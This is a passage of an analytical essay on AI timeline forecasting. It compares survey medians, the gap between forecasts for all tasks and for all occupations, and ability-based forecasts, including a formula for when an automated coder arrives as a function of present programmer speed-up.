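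The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts a much longer gap. Its median expert expects AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, with 80 per cent success, by 2030, and expects AGI 20 years later. The superforecasters' dates are 2028 and 2047. Both questions use capable professionals as the standard, so most of the gap must come from the time AI needs to progress from programming to every other non-physical occupation, and from tasks that take a working day to tasks of any length a job requires.

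The AI Impacts survey is the starkest example of forecasts that differ even though the human threshold is the same. Besides high-level machine intelligence, which covers all tasks, it asks about the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Logically, full automation can't come later, because a machine that beats the same workers at every task also beats them at the tasks that make up each job. In the December 2024 survey, however, the median forecast was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, a gap of 56 years.

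At least in the 2023 round, the two dates came from different people, because AI Impacts gave only some of the participants the question about tasks. The gap therefore doesn't mean that any one researcher gave contradictory answers. Both groups came from the same pool, so the difference in wording is the most likely cause. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests on which AI is improving fast, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. They invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses, and they suspect that people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are under-represented.

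AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the task and occupation questions as attempts to measure the same thing and merges the answers. Earlier analyses of the same survey had given 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations. The merged median is 2073, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The article finds that people have quoted the task date far more often than the occupation date. That makes researchers' expectations look earlier and more settled than they were. Merging is reasonable if respondents meant the same event both times, but it produces a date that neither group gave.

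Two older surveys asked the same people when AI would reach several milestones. Both are dated, because their respondents had never seen a modern language model. *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. The milestones included passing a Turing test, doing the schoolwork of a third-grade pupil (aged about eight) and doing science worthy of a Nobel prize. The experts disagreed about the order of the milestones as well as the dates. Anyone who expects Nobel-level science before third-grade schoolwork doesn't believe that AI will match the least able humans first and the most able last. The uneven abilities of later AI systems have made that view look sensible.

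For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked when AI could automate different shares of the tasks people are paid to do, rather than when it could match different humans. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could automate 90 per cent of these tasks within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent therefore doubled the median forecast. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the other two.

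None of these comparisons changes only the human. The Cybernews poll comes closest, and it suggests that the choice of human matters a good deal to people judging current systems. The others show that the range of tasks, the share of tasks or the wording alone can move a forecast date by 20 to 56 years.

### Forecasting abilities and effects instead

Instead of AGI, Todd would forecast abilities such as automating coding, automating AI research, doing most of the important work that people do remotely, automating scientific research, and producing the chips, solar panels and software that AI itself needs. He gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029.

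The great advantage of forecasting named abilities is that people get the dates they need. A government worried about runaway progress in AI needs to know when AI will automate AI research, whether or not the same system can also find its way around a hospital. A single date for AGI depends on when AI gains the last ability on a long list, and that ability may have no bearing on any danger or benefit. Forecasting abilities separately also lets people prepare for a system that is transformative without being general.

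Forecasts of performance on specific tasks are also easier to check than a forecast of AGI in 2050, because evidence about their accuracy arrives sooner. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, so within weeks the panel had good reason to think that it had been too cautious.

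A list of abilities can leave out the one that matters most. A system that learned any new job as fast as a person does would be more important than one that passed every item on a list drawn up in 2026. Such a list is most likely to omit jobs that don't exist yet. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the same worry about the four Metaculus tests, since a system that can't develop new abilities for itself might pass them. Its traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the tests are too weak to identify AGI, though there were only seven traders. Adding "learns new jobs" to the list would fix the omission, but somebody would then have to decide how fast the system must learn and which people to compare it with.

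The human threshold comes back in other places as well. Todd's item on remote work requires AI to do it at or below the cost of "a skilled human". AI Futures avoids any direct comparison of skill in its automated coder, but it predicts the date from how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Call the present speed-up *u* and the speed-up at which AI counts as an automated coder *U*. If *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the milestone arrives after

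*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's medians are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028. The next table changes only *u*, the present speed-up, using other figures that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead discuss.

| Present speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
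|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | The low end of a METR study of programmers | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | The high end of the same study | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | A survey of Anthropic's own staff in April 2026 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The two ends are more than two and a half years apart, partly because they describe different people. METR thinks its figures are too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think Anthropic's staff probably overrate their own speed-up. The methods also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to each difference. Because speed-up depends on the person, a forecaster has to choose whose speed-up to use.

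Forecasts of AI's effects leave out human ability. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, defined "transformative AI" as AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Todd notes that this definition captures what people care about but doesn't help them recognise in advance which system will cause such a change. Once historians agree that a change was that large, it is too late for the forecast to serve as a warning.

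In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 per cent chance by 2034. He separately estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under ten. The gap arises because companies have to adopt the systems, train them for particular uses and satisfy regulators. Two people who agreed about AI's abilities could therefore disagree by a decade about its effect on work. Separate estimates are more useful than a single date for that effect, because a reader can tell which part of the forecast was wrong. The first estimate still requires someone to decide how well an AI must do a job before it counts as able to do it.

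Even a forecast based on revenue, which seems the effect least in need of a human threshold, depends on one. AI Futures now uses revenue as one of three ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive. The group extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, but then has to guess how much that company would earn when AI could replace its engineers, which sales figures can't show. Someone replying in the discussion of the April update suggests watching for AI coding revenue to approach the combined income of all software engineers, which would make that total the human threshold.
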